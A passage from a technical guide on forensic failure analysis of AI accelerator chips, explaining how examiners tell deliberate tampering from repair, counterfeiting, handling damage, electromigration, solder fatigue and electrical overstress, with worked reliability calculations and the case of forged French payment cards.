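On an accelerator, the examiner looks for these textures on any plastic between the dies, on the lid and along the filler at the edge of each die. The filler normally forms a smooth slope, so a missing stretch or a change in colour or texture suggests that somebody later removed or added material. New plastic or glue rarely matches the original exactly. It may glow differently under ultraviolet light, absorb different infrared wavelengths or contain glass particles of a different size.

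Some of these marks come from fraud unrelated to the chip's secrets. Counterfeiters grind off a part's markings and laser on new ones, according to Olney. They sometimes thin a plastic package so much that the marking laser partly melts the wires inside. In one incident, the laser burned through the nickel and gold plating on a metal lid and exposed the iron beneath. An examiner who finds a ground or lasered surface should check whether the damage continues towards the die or stops at the markings.

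Acid is ambiguous for the same reason, and can damage the circuits of a chip that nobody has attacked. Counterfeiters use it to make old contacts look new, and Olney describes a counterfeit chip that failed after months of use because unrinsed acid remained on its pins. Moisture from a humid site mixed with the residue, and the solution seeped into the package where the plastic had separated from the metal frame. It then followed a bond wire (a fine wire linking the die to the frame) to the die and corroded the metal there.

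The path of the corrosion distinguishes accidental contamination from deliberate opening with acid better than the chemistry does. In Olney's example, the damage started at the outside pins and followed existing gaps inward. Acid used to open a package should leave a hollow above the die, or at least a patch of replaced material. Accelerators don't have the metal frame found in Olney's example, and their processor dies normally have no bond wires. But residue from cleaning or soldering could spread under the package from its edges, so the examiner should map where the residue is most concentrated before drawing a conclusion.

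### Moisture and rough handling

Packages absorb moisture from the air. Soldering a damp package makes the moisture expand rapidly, which can crack the package or force its layers apart. Engineers call this "popcorning". Olney describes a customer who left parts in damp conditions before soldering them. The plastic separated from the metal plate under the die and snapped the gold bond wires. Some parts failed on the production line, but Olney notes that such damage can also worsen in use and cause a failure later.

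Delamination alone is weak evidence of tampering, because long overheating can also cause it. It suggests opening only when there is another sign, such as a broken glue seam directly above the delaminated area.

Bending a board or pulling a package off it can crack solder joints or start a small crack in the die. Olney warns that a die crack may leave no mark on the outside, then grow with heating and cooling until it cuts a wire and the chip suddenly fails. The failure may come a year after the handling that caused the crack. Cracks in silicon usually leave a pattern on the broken face that an examiner can follow back to the starting point. A crack that starts at a chipped corner is consistent with a drop or a badly tightened cooler, but one that starts in the middle of the die, under a scratch or a small pit, needs another explanation.

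Rough handling can also leave obvious damage. 3dtested reported on an H200 accelerator, worth about $30,000, that would not power on. Most of the pins in its power connector were bent or damaged, probably because somebody had pushed the cable in too hard. A repair technician fixed it. An owner could in good faith describe such an accelerator as burned out.

### Repair and salvage

Repair is the most common innocent source of marks that look like skilled tampering, and the repair trade is largest where official support is missing. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters story from July 2025, found about a dozen companies repairing advanced NVIDIA accelerators, mainly H100s. One firm in Shenzhen handled up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. At full capacity, the two firms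 would repair 8,400 accelerators a year.

Their services ranged from software tests and fan repairs to fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, so only some of the work would disturb the package. NVIDIA has no record of this work, because it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective accelerator under warranty, which normally lasts three years. Unofficial soldering on a two-year-old accelerator is therefore more surprising in Germany, for example, than in Shenzhen.

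Repairs also make economic sense. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and BNN Bloomberg's industry sources expected a heavily used accelerator to last two to five years before needing one. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. At such prices, owners will keep repairing hardware they would once have scrapped.

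There seems to be no later public count of accelerator repairs, though reports from 2026 describe related work on a larger scale. Schräer's *China* (2026) describes video footage of a workshop turning RTX 5090 gaming cards into cards for AI servers. Workers take off the coolers, unsolder the processor and memory chips, and solder them onto new boards. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) repeats an estimate of thousands of cards a day, but that estimate comes from leaked footage and is little better than a guess. The footage is better evidence that unsoldering a large processor has become production-line work. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards of export-controlled products, and a man who considered it no big deal to unsolder a processor and give it new solder balls.

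Work inside an accelerator's package is harder because the memory stacks share the package with the processor. Some workshops in Shenzhen still remove stacks, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Smugglers pair valuable memory with a weak processor so that the package passes export controls, and the workshops then heat the package and pry the memory off. Too much heat can warp or crack the stacks, and the failure rate is reportedly high. The president of Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, had earlier called such recovery impossible. If the reports are right, a heat-warped accelerator with a missing stack may only have been stripped for parts.

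#### Signs of rework

Soldering leaves flux, a chemical that cleans metal so that solder will stick. A repairer may leave sticky residue around the package or scrub the area until it's cleaner than the rest of the board. Some repairers also prefer leaded solder because it needs less heat. Olney gives typical peak soldering temperatures of 220 to 235°C with lead and 240 to 260°C without it. An X-ray fluorescence instrument, which identifies elements from the X-rays they give off, can detect the lead without damaging the joint. Leaded joints under one package on an otherwise lead-free board are strong evidence that somebody resoldered that package.

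Each time the solder melts, a brittle layer between it and its pad also thickens. Years of running hot have the same effect, and the processor runs hotter than most of its neighbours, so a thick layer is weaker evidence of repair than a change of solder. CT may also show uneven or bridged joints. If the repairer heated the package too quickly, an acoustic scan may show fresh gaps in the filler around the smaller bumps.

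Repairers also add wires, which look more suspicious than any of this. Tom's Hardware described the repair of an RTX 5090 with a cracked circuit board, in which the technician put new solder balls on the processor, replaced a memory chip twice and ran many wires across the broken connections. To tell such wires from an attacker's, the examiner can trace each one and compare it with the board's circuit diagram. A repair wire restores a connection that the designers intended, so a wire that creates a new connection, particularly to a security component, is much harder to explain as a repair.

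Images may also miss a worn or substituted die in a package that looks intact. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) proposes measuring the die's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, which differs between genuine chips and recycled or counterfeit ones. Burn damage probably changes the impedance too, so the method suits returned chips that still work.

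A chip that has had an honest repair may also have been tampered with. A package is easier to examine or open once it is off its board, and the repair will explain many of the marks. But a repairer has little reason to cut or polish the silicon. If a shop says it replaced a voltage regulator, the repair marks should be around the regulator, and the examiner should ask about any new solder on the processor.

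| Trace | Innocent cause | Test that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh heat-conducting material | Cooler service | Check the service procedure for that server, then look for abrasive or glue in the material |
| Two layers of lid glue | Earlier failure analysis | Ask the manufacturer for its record of opening the chip |
| Acid residue or corrosion | Poor cleaning, flux or counterfeiting | Map the path: inward from the contacts, or down from a hollow above the die |
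| Ground or lasered surface | False markings | Measure the depth and see whether the damage continues towards the die |
| Patch of different plastic or filler | Repair, or variation in manufacture | Compare its composition with a reference chip and look for a cavity beneath it |
| Delamination | Moisture during soldering, or overheating | Look for a broken seam or missing material above the gap |
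| Cracked die | Drop, bent board or uneven cooler pressure | Follow the crack to its starting point |
| Leaded solder or flux residue | Replacement of a failed part | Compare neighbouring joints and the repair record |
| Added wire | Repair of a broken connection | Compare the new connection with the circuit diagram |

These tests sort marks into likelier and less likely explanations, and several of them depend on records that a dishonest owner could invent.

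### The forged payment cards

Package examination succeeded against skilled opponents in a French criminal investigation of payment-card fraud. In *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) considered the fraud the most sophisticated of its kind found up to then. Ferradi's slides of the same title set out the examination step by step.

In May 2011, the French banks' card association noticed that a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier were being used in Belgium. The fraud involved 40 modified cards and 7,000 transactions, and the net loss was less than €600,000. A year before, academic researchers had shown that a device placed between a card and a shop's payment terminal could interfere with their messages. The researchers used a bulky circuit board, but the forgers made a device that worked on the same principle and fitted inside a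 card.

The plastic behind the seized card's chip was deformed, as happens when somebody heats a card to about 80°C to soften the glue and remove the chip module. Traces of glue surrounded the replacement module, and the engraving "FUN" identified it as a FUNcard, a programmable card containing a small processor and a separate memory chip. The card was also 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres thicker than it should have been, so something else was probably underneath.

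The examiners X-rayed the forgery and compared it with an ordinary FUNcard. The forgery contained a second chip module, along with wires and welds that the FUNcard lacked. They then photographed it in near-infrared light (800 to 1,000 nanometres), where materials that look alike to the eye can reflect light differently. The chip from a stolen card stood out in these photographs.

Electronic tests supported the images. The account number and name on the plastic matched those on the magnetic stripe, but the chip sent the terminal a different number and a different person's name. The forgers had combined parts of two genuine cards. The examiners could not read the FUNcard's program because the forgers had locked it.

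The examiners' working theory was that the FUNcard relayed messages between the terminal and the stolen chip, but they found no signal at a point where they expected one, which contradicted the theory. They found the explanation when they went back to the X-ray, and Ferradi attributes the missing signal to a deliberate measure against forensic examination.

They confirmed the theory by measuring how much power the card drew during a transaction. The pattern showed that the FUNcard relayed most commands to the stolen chip. But when the terminal sent the command to check a PIN, the FUNcard replied without passing it on, so a thief could enter any PIN.

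The examiners finished these tests before asking the judge for permission to cut the card open. Inside, they found the welded wires and the original chip, which the forgers had clipped from its card, and they could match the outline of the cut.

A failed accelerator would be much harder to examine than the forged card. The card still worked, so the examiners could test their theory by watching it send false responses to a terminal, but a dead accelerator may not respond at all. The forgers had also added a whole chip, which is easy to see on an X-ray, while someone tampering with an accelerator may change only a few wires too small for an X-ray to resolve. The examiners had genuine FUNcards for comparison, and bank records had already shown that something was wrong. Above all, hardly anyone repairs payment cards, so a welded wire inside one has no ordinary explanation. Even with these advantages,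 the analysis took three months of full-time work.

### Marks made by the laboratory

The laboratory eventually has to open the package, and its tools leave the same kinds of marks it was looking for. Prying off a lid scratches the frame, acid leaves residue, and milling leaves grooves. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues note that dye tests, in which analysts soak a joint in dye and then pull it apart to find cracks, also permanently alter the specimen.

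Unsoldering the package melts every joint again and can cause popcorning if the package is damp. An acoustic scan increases that risk because it puts the package in water. The laboratory should bake the package dry, following the maker's instructions, before unsoldering it, and repeat the acoustic scan afterward. If a gap appears only in the second scan, the laboratory caused it.

Olney's paper has a good example of how to record such damage. A fan failed in an audio amplifier, and the heat weakened the bonds between the wires and the die in one of its chips. When the analysts removed the plastic, one bond came off completely. The paper notes in the photograph's caption that this happened during decapsulation. Without that note, a later reader could have mistaken the detached bond for part of the original failure or for damage by someone who had opened the chip earlier.

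For a disputed accelerator, the laboratory should log which tool touched which area, and leave part of the lid seam and filler untouched for another laboratory to examine. If it can spare a reference chip, it should open that one first with the same tools, to record the marks they leave on a package nobody else has opened.

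## Recognising wear-out

After examining the package, the laboratory looks for the fault itself. A processor die has too many wires to check one by one, so analysts first narrow the search to a small area, a step called fault localisation, and then cut into the chip there. In a tampering case, cutting only in that area also protects the rest of the die, which may hold other evidence.

### Finding the fault site

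Lock-in thermography detects very faint heat signals. The instrument switches the chip's power on and off at a steady rhythm while an infrared camera films the chip, and software isolates the signal by keeping only the warming that follows the same rhythm. Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) worked with a detection limit of ten millionths of a degree in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*. Heat from a deeper fault takes longer to reach the surface, so the delay also shows roughly how deep the fault is.

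Infrared imaging works poorly when a lid or other package structure covers the surface, according to *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026). The cooler and any lid therefore have to come off first. *Application of lock-in thermography for failure analysis in integrated circuits* gives the resolution limit as about 5 micrometres, or 1.5 with a special lens. If the narrowest wires repeat every 40 nanometres, a spot 5 micrometres across covers 125 of them in a single layer.

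A second method scans the die with a laser that slightly warms each point while an instrument monitors the supply current or voltage. Warming a faulty path changes its resistance, which shifts the reading. Infrared lasers pass through silicon, so this works from the back of a face-down die. It works poorly on a fault surrounded by metal, which blocks the light and carries the heat away.

Magnetic current imaging avoids that problem because magnetic fields pass through metal, silicon and plastic. A sensor maps the field above the chip, and software works out where the current flows. The standard sensor, a superconducting device called a SQUID, resolves only about 50 to 100 micrometres, according to Kehayias, Walraven and colleagues (2023) in *High-Resolution Short-Circuit Fault Localization in a Multi-Layer Integrated Circuit*. They tested a newer diamond sensor, which located faults to within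 a few micrometres. It found six faults on two dies with short circuits, including two that were at first too weak for the laser method to detect.

But the diamond sensor has to be close to the fault. Kehayias and colleagues estimated that a strong fault would be detectable from about 150 micrometres away. If an accelerator's processor die is 0.78 millimetres thick, a sensor resting on its back is about five times too far away to detect such a fault at the same current. The laboratory could thin the die, but only after recording any scratches or polish marks on the back.

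Laboratories often need several of these methods. Galloway's *Failure Analysis* (2024) describes a case from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which a voltage comparator chip drew too much current. Electrical tests found an unwanted path of about 134,000 ohms between two inputs. The analysts removed the lid and saw no damage. Ordinary thermal imaging showed no hot spot, and two laser methods were inconclusive. Lock-in thermography then detected heat around a capacitor. The analysts etched away the layers above the capacitor and found a pinhole in its insulation.

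The leak was hard to find because it produced so little heat. At 5 volts, for example, a 134,000-ohm path gives off about 0.2 milliwatts. But even a large current doesn't always produce a visible hot spot. In another of Galloway's cases, thermal imaging missed a short circuit of only 4.4 ohms, which magnetic imaging traced to the edge of the die.

Faults are much harder to find in a stacked package than in a comparator, because heat and magnetic signals from different layers overlap. Bisgin and colleagues found one in an iPhone processor package. Lock-in thermography pointed to the corner of a small component on the underside, magnetic imaging showed the current ending there, and a CT scan revealed a crack connecting power to ground. The result is encouraging, but the researchers work for the company that makes the diamond microscope, and they leave memory stacks and interposers for later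 work.

Newer designs may be harder still. In *Failure Analysis in Transition*, Kottur, Takia and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 100 people in the chip industry. Of these, 54% chose hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without solder, as the hardest new architecture to analyse. Another 14% chose backside power delivery, which puts the power wiring on the back of the die, where it blocks the view through the silicon that infrared cameras and lasers rely on.

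A steady current can't flow through a completely broken wire, so analysts can instead send a high-frequency signal down it and map the signal's magnetic field to the point where the signal stops. *Defect Localization in Flip-Chip Devices Using Space-Domain Reflectometry and Magnetic Current Imaging* (2023) concludes that magnetic methods can find both breaks and short circuits in stacked packages without taking them apart. This is useful in a tampering case because either ageing or a deliberate cut can break a wire.

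### Electromigration

Ochs divides failure mechanisms into overstress, which exceeds what a part can withstand, and wear-out, which builds up over time. Electromigration is the form of wear-out most likely to resemble a cut. Electrons flowing through a wire push its metal atoms from the cathode, where the electrons enter, towards the anode, where they leave. A void opens at the cathode, and a mound called a hillock may grow at the anode. The current arrows on circuit diagrams point in the opposite direction to the electron flow, so an examiner who assumes they show the electrons' direction will look for the void at the wrong end.

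Voids tend to form near vias, the short vertical connections between wiring layers. Sapatnekar (2026), in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, explains that a thin barrier lines the copper and stops atoms from crossing between layers. The atoms that the wire loses at the cathode are therefore not replaced through the via. Under the microscope, the void appears as a hollow inside the metal, often with the lining still in place.

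Resistance usually rises before the wire fails completely, and engineers commonly count a 10% increase as failure. The void's position affects how quickly this happens. According to *Recent Progress in Physics-Based Modeling of Electromigration in Integrated Circuit Interconnects*, a void under a via can cover the bottom of the via and break the circuit early, while one above a via raises the resistance gradually.

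Current direction is most useful as evidence in power wiring, where it rarely changes. Signal wires carry current both ways, so each reversal repairs some of the damage, and a void can form at either end.

Some wires are too short to fail this way. As atoms collect at the anode, pressure builds and pushes them back. If the current density (the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area) multiplied by the wire's length is below a critical value, this pressure balances the force from the current before a void can form. Engineers call such a wire immortal. Rothe, Lienig and colleagues (2026) measured a critical value of 6,839 amperes per centimetre in *Experimental Characterization of Electromigration-Induced Stress Evolution in a 22nm-Technology*. At that value, a wire carrying a million amperes per square centimetre would have to be longer than about 68 micrometres to fail this way.

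This gives the examiner a quick test. A broken wire 20 micrometres long at that current density has a product of 2,000 amperes per centimetre, less than a third of the critical value, so electromigration is a poor explanation. The critical value depends on the manufacturing process, so the examiner needs the figure for that process from the chip's manufacturer. Sapatnekar also warns that stress builds across connected segments, and a segment with less current can fail before its neighbour. The calculation therefore has to cover the whole connected wire in that layer.

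### Could the wire have failed by now?

For longer wires, the examiner can ask whether electromigration had enough time to cause the break. Chip makers still base most of their limits on Black's equation:

MTTF = A · j^(−n) · exp(Ea / kT)

- MTTF is the mean time to failure for a group of identical wires.
- A is a constant that depends on the wire's material and shape.
- j is the current density.
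- n sets how strongly current density affects lifetime. It is usually between 1 and 2. In Rovitto's *Black's Equation*, a value near 2 means that most of the lifetime passes before a void forms, and a value near 1 means that the void's growth takes most of the time.
- exp is the exponential function.
- Ea is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move, in electronvolts (eV).
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 eV per kelvin.
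- T is the wire's temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius figure plus 273.15.

Temperature has a large effect. GlobalSino's *Activation Energy for Electromigration (EM)* gives an activation energy of about 0.9 eV for copper wires with a common type of insulating cap. Suppose such a wire runs at 105°C instead of 85°C, with the same current. Dividing the lifetime at 85°C by the lifetime at 105°C cancels A and j:

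exp[(0.9 / 8.617 × 10^−5) × (1/358.15 − 1/378.15)] = exp(1.54) ≈ 4.7

The extra 20 degrees shortens the wire's life by a factor of about 4.7. With an activation energy (Ea) of 0.7 eV the factor would be 3.3, and with 1.0 eV it would be 5.5, so the examiner should ask the manufacturer how precisely it knows Ea. JEDEC's *Standard Method for Calculating the Electromigration Model Parameters* (1998) explains how to estimate n and Ea with confidence intervals.

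Comparing a chip's age with the average life of its wires would be a mistake, because some wires fail much earlier. For the longest wires that Rothe and colleagues tested, the logarithm of the lifetime had a standard deviation of about 0.5. With that spread, 95% of wires fail between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the median life, and one in a million fails by 9% of it. An accelerator has so many wires that these early failures matter most. The examiner should start from the time by which the manufacturer expects a small, stated fraction to fail, then convert it to the chip's actual conditions:

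t2 = t1 × (j1 / j2)^n × exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T2 − 1/T1)]

Here t1, j1 and T1 are the time, current density and temperature in the manufacturer's specification, and t2, j2 and T2 are the values for the returned chip.

For example, suppose the manufacturer designed a power wire so that electromigration would break it in no more than one chip in 1,000 within 10 years, at 105°C and the maximum permitted current. The returned chip is three years old. Its logs show a steady 85°C, and the manufacturer calculates that the wire carried 80% of the permitted current. If n is 1, the lower current multiplies the wire's life by 1.25, and the lower temperature multiplies it by a further 4.7. The wire would then take nearly 60 years to reach the same one-in-1,000 risk of failure.

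Electromigration at three years would be surprising in such a wire. To reach the same risk in three years at that current, the wire would have had to run at about 126°C the whole time. The examiner can check the logs and the cooling system for signs that it ran that hot.

If the temperature varied, the examiner can add up the ageing from each period. At constant current, one year at 105°C and two years at 85°C age the wire as much as 6.7 years at 85°C.

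A mismatch between the calculation and the damage does not prove tampering. The failed wire may have been hotter than the recorded temperature, because current heats the wire and the chip's temperature sensors may be some distance away. A narrow spot left in the wire during manufacturing also raises the current density there. Galloway reports that manufacturing defects accounted for 23% of the conclusions in Goddard's failure analyses from 2017 to 2024, although most of the defective parts were capacitors. The owner could also have altered the temperature log.

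More detailed physical models do not remove this uncertainty. Rothe and colleagues fitted one such model to their measurements in two ways. The first fit overestimated the life of the longest wires about fivefold, and the second underestimated the life of short wires by 71% to 97%. An examiner can reasonably question a failure that came at a twentieth of the predicted life, but not one that came at half of it.

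### Voids without current

Copper can also develop voids when no current is flowing, a process called stress voiding. As a new chip cools from the high temperatures of manufacture, the materials around the copper shrink less than it would on its own, which puts it under tension. Gaps left by missing atoms in the metal's crystal structure then drift together and form a void, which relieves the tension.

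Hall, Allman and Bhatt (2008), in *Impact of Via Interactions and Metal Slotting on Stress Induced Voiding*, studied stress-induced voiding by storing wafers in an oven. They found hump-shaped voids under vias that landed on wide areas of copper. Failure came fastest at about 175°C, because atoms move more slowly at lower temperatures and there is less tension to drive them at higher ones. Vias connected to more copper failed much sooner. In one comparison, 10% of the test chains failed within 25,000 hours when each via connected to one square micrometre of copper, but within nine hours when each connected to 360 square micrometres.

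Those chips came from a much older manufacturing process, so the times do not apply to an accelerator, but the location of the gap is still a useful clue. Stress voiding is a likely cause if the gap is directly under a via on a wide piece of metal. It can explain a break that may look suspicious because the circuit rarely carried current, which rules out electromigration. The electrical record may not help much, since the connections in these tests broke without a noticeable rise in resistance beforehand.

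### Ageing in the transistors

Every transistor has a thin insulating layer under its gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. Voltage across this layer gradually creates defects in it. When enough of these defects connect, current leaks through the layer. This failure is called gate-oxide breakdown. The leak may grow into a short circuit or stop the transistor from switching properly.

The damage can be only a few nanometres across. An examiner usually needs electrical measurements to find the transistor, then a transmission electron microscope to see the damage. This microscope passes electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because a brief excess voltage can also puncture the insulation. Galloway describes the pinhole in the NASA comparator only as electrical damage. A leakage current that grew over several weeks would support ageing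 as the cause, as would other weakened transistors with a similar history. Neither cause leaves a hole through the wiring above, so an examiner is unlikely to mistake gate-oxide breakdown for a cut.

Transistors can also age without breaking. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, shifts as charge becomes trapped in or near the insulation. Heat and a steady gate voltage cause one form of this drift, called bias temperature instability. Energetic electrons moving through the transistor cause another, called hot-carrier degradation. AnySilicon's *Common IC Failure Mechanisms and Their Causes* notes that a chip can keep working as its electrical characteristics gradually change.

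Drift is not visible under a microscope. The chip becomes slower, and it may make errors at full speed that disappear when the examiner lowers the clock speed or raises the voltage. The best test is to measure the chip's highest reliable speed at several voltages and compare the results with the factory's original results or, if those are unavailable, with a reference chip's.

These measurements can also test the owner's account. If the owner reports three years of constant use but the transistors perform like new, the laboratory may have the wrong chip or a false service history. The comparison is only approximate, because new chips differ from one another and some of the drift reverses when the power is off, so a chip that has been in storage for months will seem slightly younger than it is.

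### Solder fatigue

Heating and cooling strain the solder joints because silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and a typical package substrate by about 15. If a package warmed by 60 degrees and nothing restrained it, a point on the substrate 20 millimetres from the centre would move about 14 micrometres further than the silicon above it. The hard filler around the small bumps prevents most of this movement, but the solder still bends slightly each time the chip heats up or cools down, and it cracks after enough cycles.

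Fatigue cracks usually start in the solder joints under the most strain, often near the corners of the die or package. In cross-section, the crack runs through the solder close to a pad, and the metal grains beside it may have coarsened. Joints nearer the centre often have shorter cracks or none. AnySilicon lists the electrical signs as raised resistance, an intermittent connection and an open circuit. The connection may fail only when the package is hot, so the examiner should measure it while changing the temperature.

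Current can also damage solder, through electromigration, but in a different pattern. *Electromigration Mechanism of Failure in Flip-Chip Solder Joints* describes separate voids that grow and merge where the solder meets the layer of mixed metal at the pad. These voids were more likely where the current was densest, whereas fatigue damage should be concentrated where the mechanical strain is greatest. Prying the package upward may tear many joints at once, with the worst damage near the lifted edge and few signs of gradual cracking.

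The power log is another way to check whether wear explains the damage. An accelerator that ran at a steady load for two years went through far fewer heating cycles than one that switched between heavy work and idling several times a day. Severe fatigue is therefore harder to explain in the steadily loaded accelerator, unless its cooler was faulty.

### A void and a cut compared

A gap in a copper wire might be an electromigration void, or somebody might have cut the wire. The table lists the features that best distinguish the two.

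| Feature | Electromigration void | Deliberate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Usually beside a via, at the end where electrons enter | Anywhere that would change the circuit's function |
| Displaced metal | Possibly a hillock at the other end | No hillock caused by the cut |
| Edge of the gap | Often rounded or following the crystal structure of the copper | Often straight, and may continue into the surrounding insulation |
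| Foreign material | None from the void itself | Possibly residue from the cutting tool or new filling |
| Layers between the wire and the surface | Undisturbed | A hole or a repaired patch along the route to the wire |
| Neighbouring wires | Similar ageing where current and temperature are similar | No particular reason for matching damage |

The undisturbed layers are the strongest evidence of wear-out. A void forms inside a sealed wire, whereas a cutting tool has to pass through the surrounding layers to reach it. On an accelerator, the tool could come through the silicon from the back, so the examiner should check the layers on both sides of the wire. The laboratory also has to preserve those layers while exposing the gap. Kottur and colleagues warn that exposing a structure can smear the boundaries between materials or remove evidence. Cutting the cross-section from the side and approaching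 the gap slowly keeps the material above and below it in view.

Hillocks are a less reliable sign of wear-out. *Chip-Level Electromigration Reliability Evaluation with Multiple On-Die Variation Effects* (Airani and Guttal, 2017) explains that in the copper wires of modern chips, voids form much faster than metal pushes out at the other end. A missing hillock is therefore weak evidence of a cut. Finding one is more informative if it sits where a barrier would have stopped the moving atoms. *Effect of Bonding Strength on Electromigration Failure in Cu–Cu Bumps* reports a hillock at such a barrier in copper joints that had carried current for 5,022 hours.

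Electromigration can also cause damage outside the usual positions. *The electromigration effect revisited* reports voids and hillocks all along a copper test strip, with the worst damage near the cathode and around the middle. The strip was 80 micrometres wide, far wider than most wires on a chip, so the result may not apply to narrow wires with barriers at their ends. Even so, an unusual position alone is not enough to conclude that somebody cut the wire.

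The shape of the gap can also mislead. *In Situ Atomic-Scale Investigation of Electromigration Behavior in Cu–Cu Joints* describes voids observed under an electron microscope as current flowed. Their surfaces began as tiny steps and became smooth, following planes in the copper crystal, so wear can leave either rough or smooth edges. In *Morphology of Electromigration-Induced Damage and Failure in Al Alloy Thin Film Conductors*, Sanchez, McKnelly and Morris found that aluminium wires often broke at narrow slits, while larger voids nearby did not break the wire. Seen from above, such a slit could look much like a cut.

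An examiner should look at the surrounding wires before relying on the shape of one gap. Power wiring forms a grid with many parallel paths. When one wire fails, the others carry more current and age faster, according to Sapatnekar, and the chip may keep working with a lower voltage in that area. A chip that failed from electromigration in its power grid will probably have several voids at different stages. If the only damaged wire carried little current and its neighbours look new, the examiner needs another explanation, such as a void left by the factory or a cut.

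The comparison stops working if the fault site has melted. As a void grows, the current crowds into the remaining metal and heats it, sometimes enough to destroy the original void. In *Observation of Joule Heating-Assisted Electromigration Failure Mechanisms for Dual Damascene Cu/SiO₂ Interconnects*, Chang, Gan and colleagues (2003) often found a melted patch or crater where electromigration had broken wires in the top metal layer. They saw similar damage in wires they had aged only briefly and then overheated with a rising current. Melting can also destroy the clean edge of a cut. The examiner must then rely on less damaged areas nearby, and may be unable to establish how the gap began.

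### Wear and tampering on the same chip

Finding real wear-out does not rule out tampering. An examiner might correctly blame a worn power wire for the failure and miss a cut elsewhere on the die, so the laboratory should also inspect the circuits that store the private key and enforce the chip's security rules.

Tampering can also speed up wear-out. A changed connection may send more current through a wire than its designers intended. Thinned silicon spreads heat less effectively, so parts of the die may run hotter. Any electromigration void that results is genuine wear-out, but its root cause is the tampering.

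The reverse mistake is to find a cut and assume it caused the failure. The examiner should test whether the damaged circuit could have produced the recorded symptoms, and should report the cause of failure separately from any signs of tampering.

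## Interpreting electrical overstress and overheating

Melted metal or burned silicon is poor evidence of intent. Heat destroys the traces that would show how the damage began, and many different events can leave the same burn. *Electrical Overstress (EOS) Protection Guidelines for AM26xx and C2000 Microcontrollers* (Nagalikar, Kulkarni and Whiles, 2026) cites industry data that attribute 30 to 40% of semiconductor failures to electrical overstress, so an examiner should expect to find burned accelerators even if nobody has tampered with them.

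### Discharge and overstress

Electrostatic discharge (ESD) is a sudden transfer of charge between two objects at different voltages, such as a technician's finger and a connector. According to Ansys, an engineering-software company, it lasts 1 nanosecond to 1 microsecond and mainly happens during manufacturing and handling. Electrical overstress usually affects a running chip. It lasts longer than about 100 to 1,000 nanoseconds, typically around a millisecond.

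Discharges also involve higher voltages than overstress. Nagalikar and colleagues give typical ranges of 1,000 to 8,000 volts for discharges and 5 to 50 volts for overstress. An accelerator's processor runs on roughly one volt, so even 5 volts could destroy it.

In Compliance's *Rethinking Electrical Overstress* points out that a discharge is an event that may or may not harm anything, while overstress is defined relative to the limits of a particular part. A discharge that exceeds those limits is one kind of overstress, although many laboratories use "overstress" only for longer events.

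According to *Electrostatic Discharge, Electrical Overstress, and Latchup in VLSI Microelectronics*, damage from the discharge when a charged person touches a chip is typically confined to one or a few circuit elements. Overstress that lasts longer than such a discharge can melt a much wider area. Welsher's *Electrical Overstress* (2012) gives some clues to the type of stress: too much current tends to melt wires, too much power tends to melt larger areas, and too much voltage tends to damage the places where the circuit breaks down first.

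Temperature distinguishes overstress from electromigration in a wire. Banerjee (2001) gives normal operating conditions as 400,000 to 600,000 amperes per square centimetre at 85 to 100°C, and metal atoms drift slowly under these conditions. Wires that failed from a short pulse carried more than 10 million amperes per square centimetre and reached about 1,000°C, so they melted. Beads of resolidified metal at a break are consistent with overstress, but a worn wire can also melt as it fails.

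Banerjee also found direct evidence that a pulse can damage a wire without breaking it. A wire weakened this way might not fail until months later, by which time the owner may have forgotten the event, if they ever knew about it.

### How pulse length affects the damage

A short pulse needs more power than a long one to destroy the same circuit. The standard account comes from Wunsch and Bell (1968), in *Determination of Threshold Failure Levels of Semiconductor Diodes and Transistors*. Wunsch and Bell tested about 80 types of silicon diode and transistor with pulses of 0.1 to 20 microseconds, at up to 2 kilowatts. The relation named after them is:

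P = K × A / √t

- P is the power needed to destroy a junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of silicon.
- A is the area of the junction.
- t is the length of the pulse.
- K is a constant that depends on how well silicon stores and conducts heat, and on how hot the junction has to get before it fails.

The square root comes from the way heat spreads. According to the EOS/ESD Association, an industry body, the model treats the junction as a flat heat source in a large block of silicon and assumes that the junction fails at a critical temperature. Heat has more time to flow away during a longer pulse, but the distance it travels grows only with the square root of time.

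Suppose a junction fails when a 20-microsecond pulse delivers 50 watts. A 0.2-microsecond pulse is 100 times shorter, so it needs √100 = 10 times the power, or 500 watts, to cause the same failure. Despite its higher power, the short pulse puts only 0.1 millijoules of energy into the chip (500 watts × 0.2 microseconds), compared with 1 millijoule for the long pulse (50 watts × 20 microseconds).

This also helps explain why longer events leave larger burns. In time t, heat travels roughly √(D × t) through silicon, where D, the thermal diffusivity, is about 0.8 square centimetres per second at room temperature. Heat therefore travels about 3 micrometres in 100 nanoseconds and 0.3 millimetres in a millisecond. The real distances are shorter because hot silicon conducts heat less well, but the difference remains large.

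An examiner can't use this calculation to identify the event that caused a failure, because it gives only the minimum power that causes failure at each pulse length. The junction in the example would fail at 50 watts for 20 microseconds, at 500 watts for 0.2 microseconds, or at any higher power for either duration. *In Compliance* adds that the usual curve leaves out how quickly the pulse rises, which affects where and how a chip fails.

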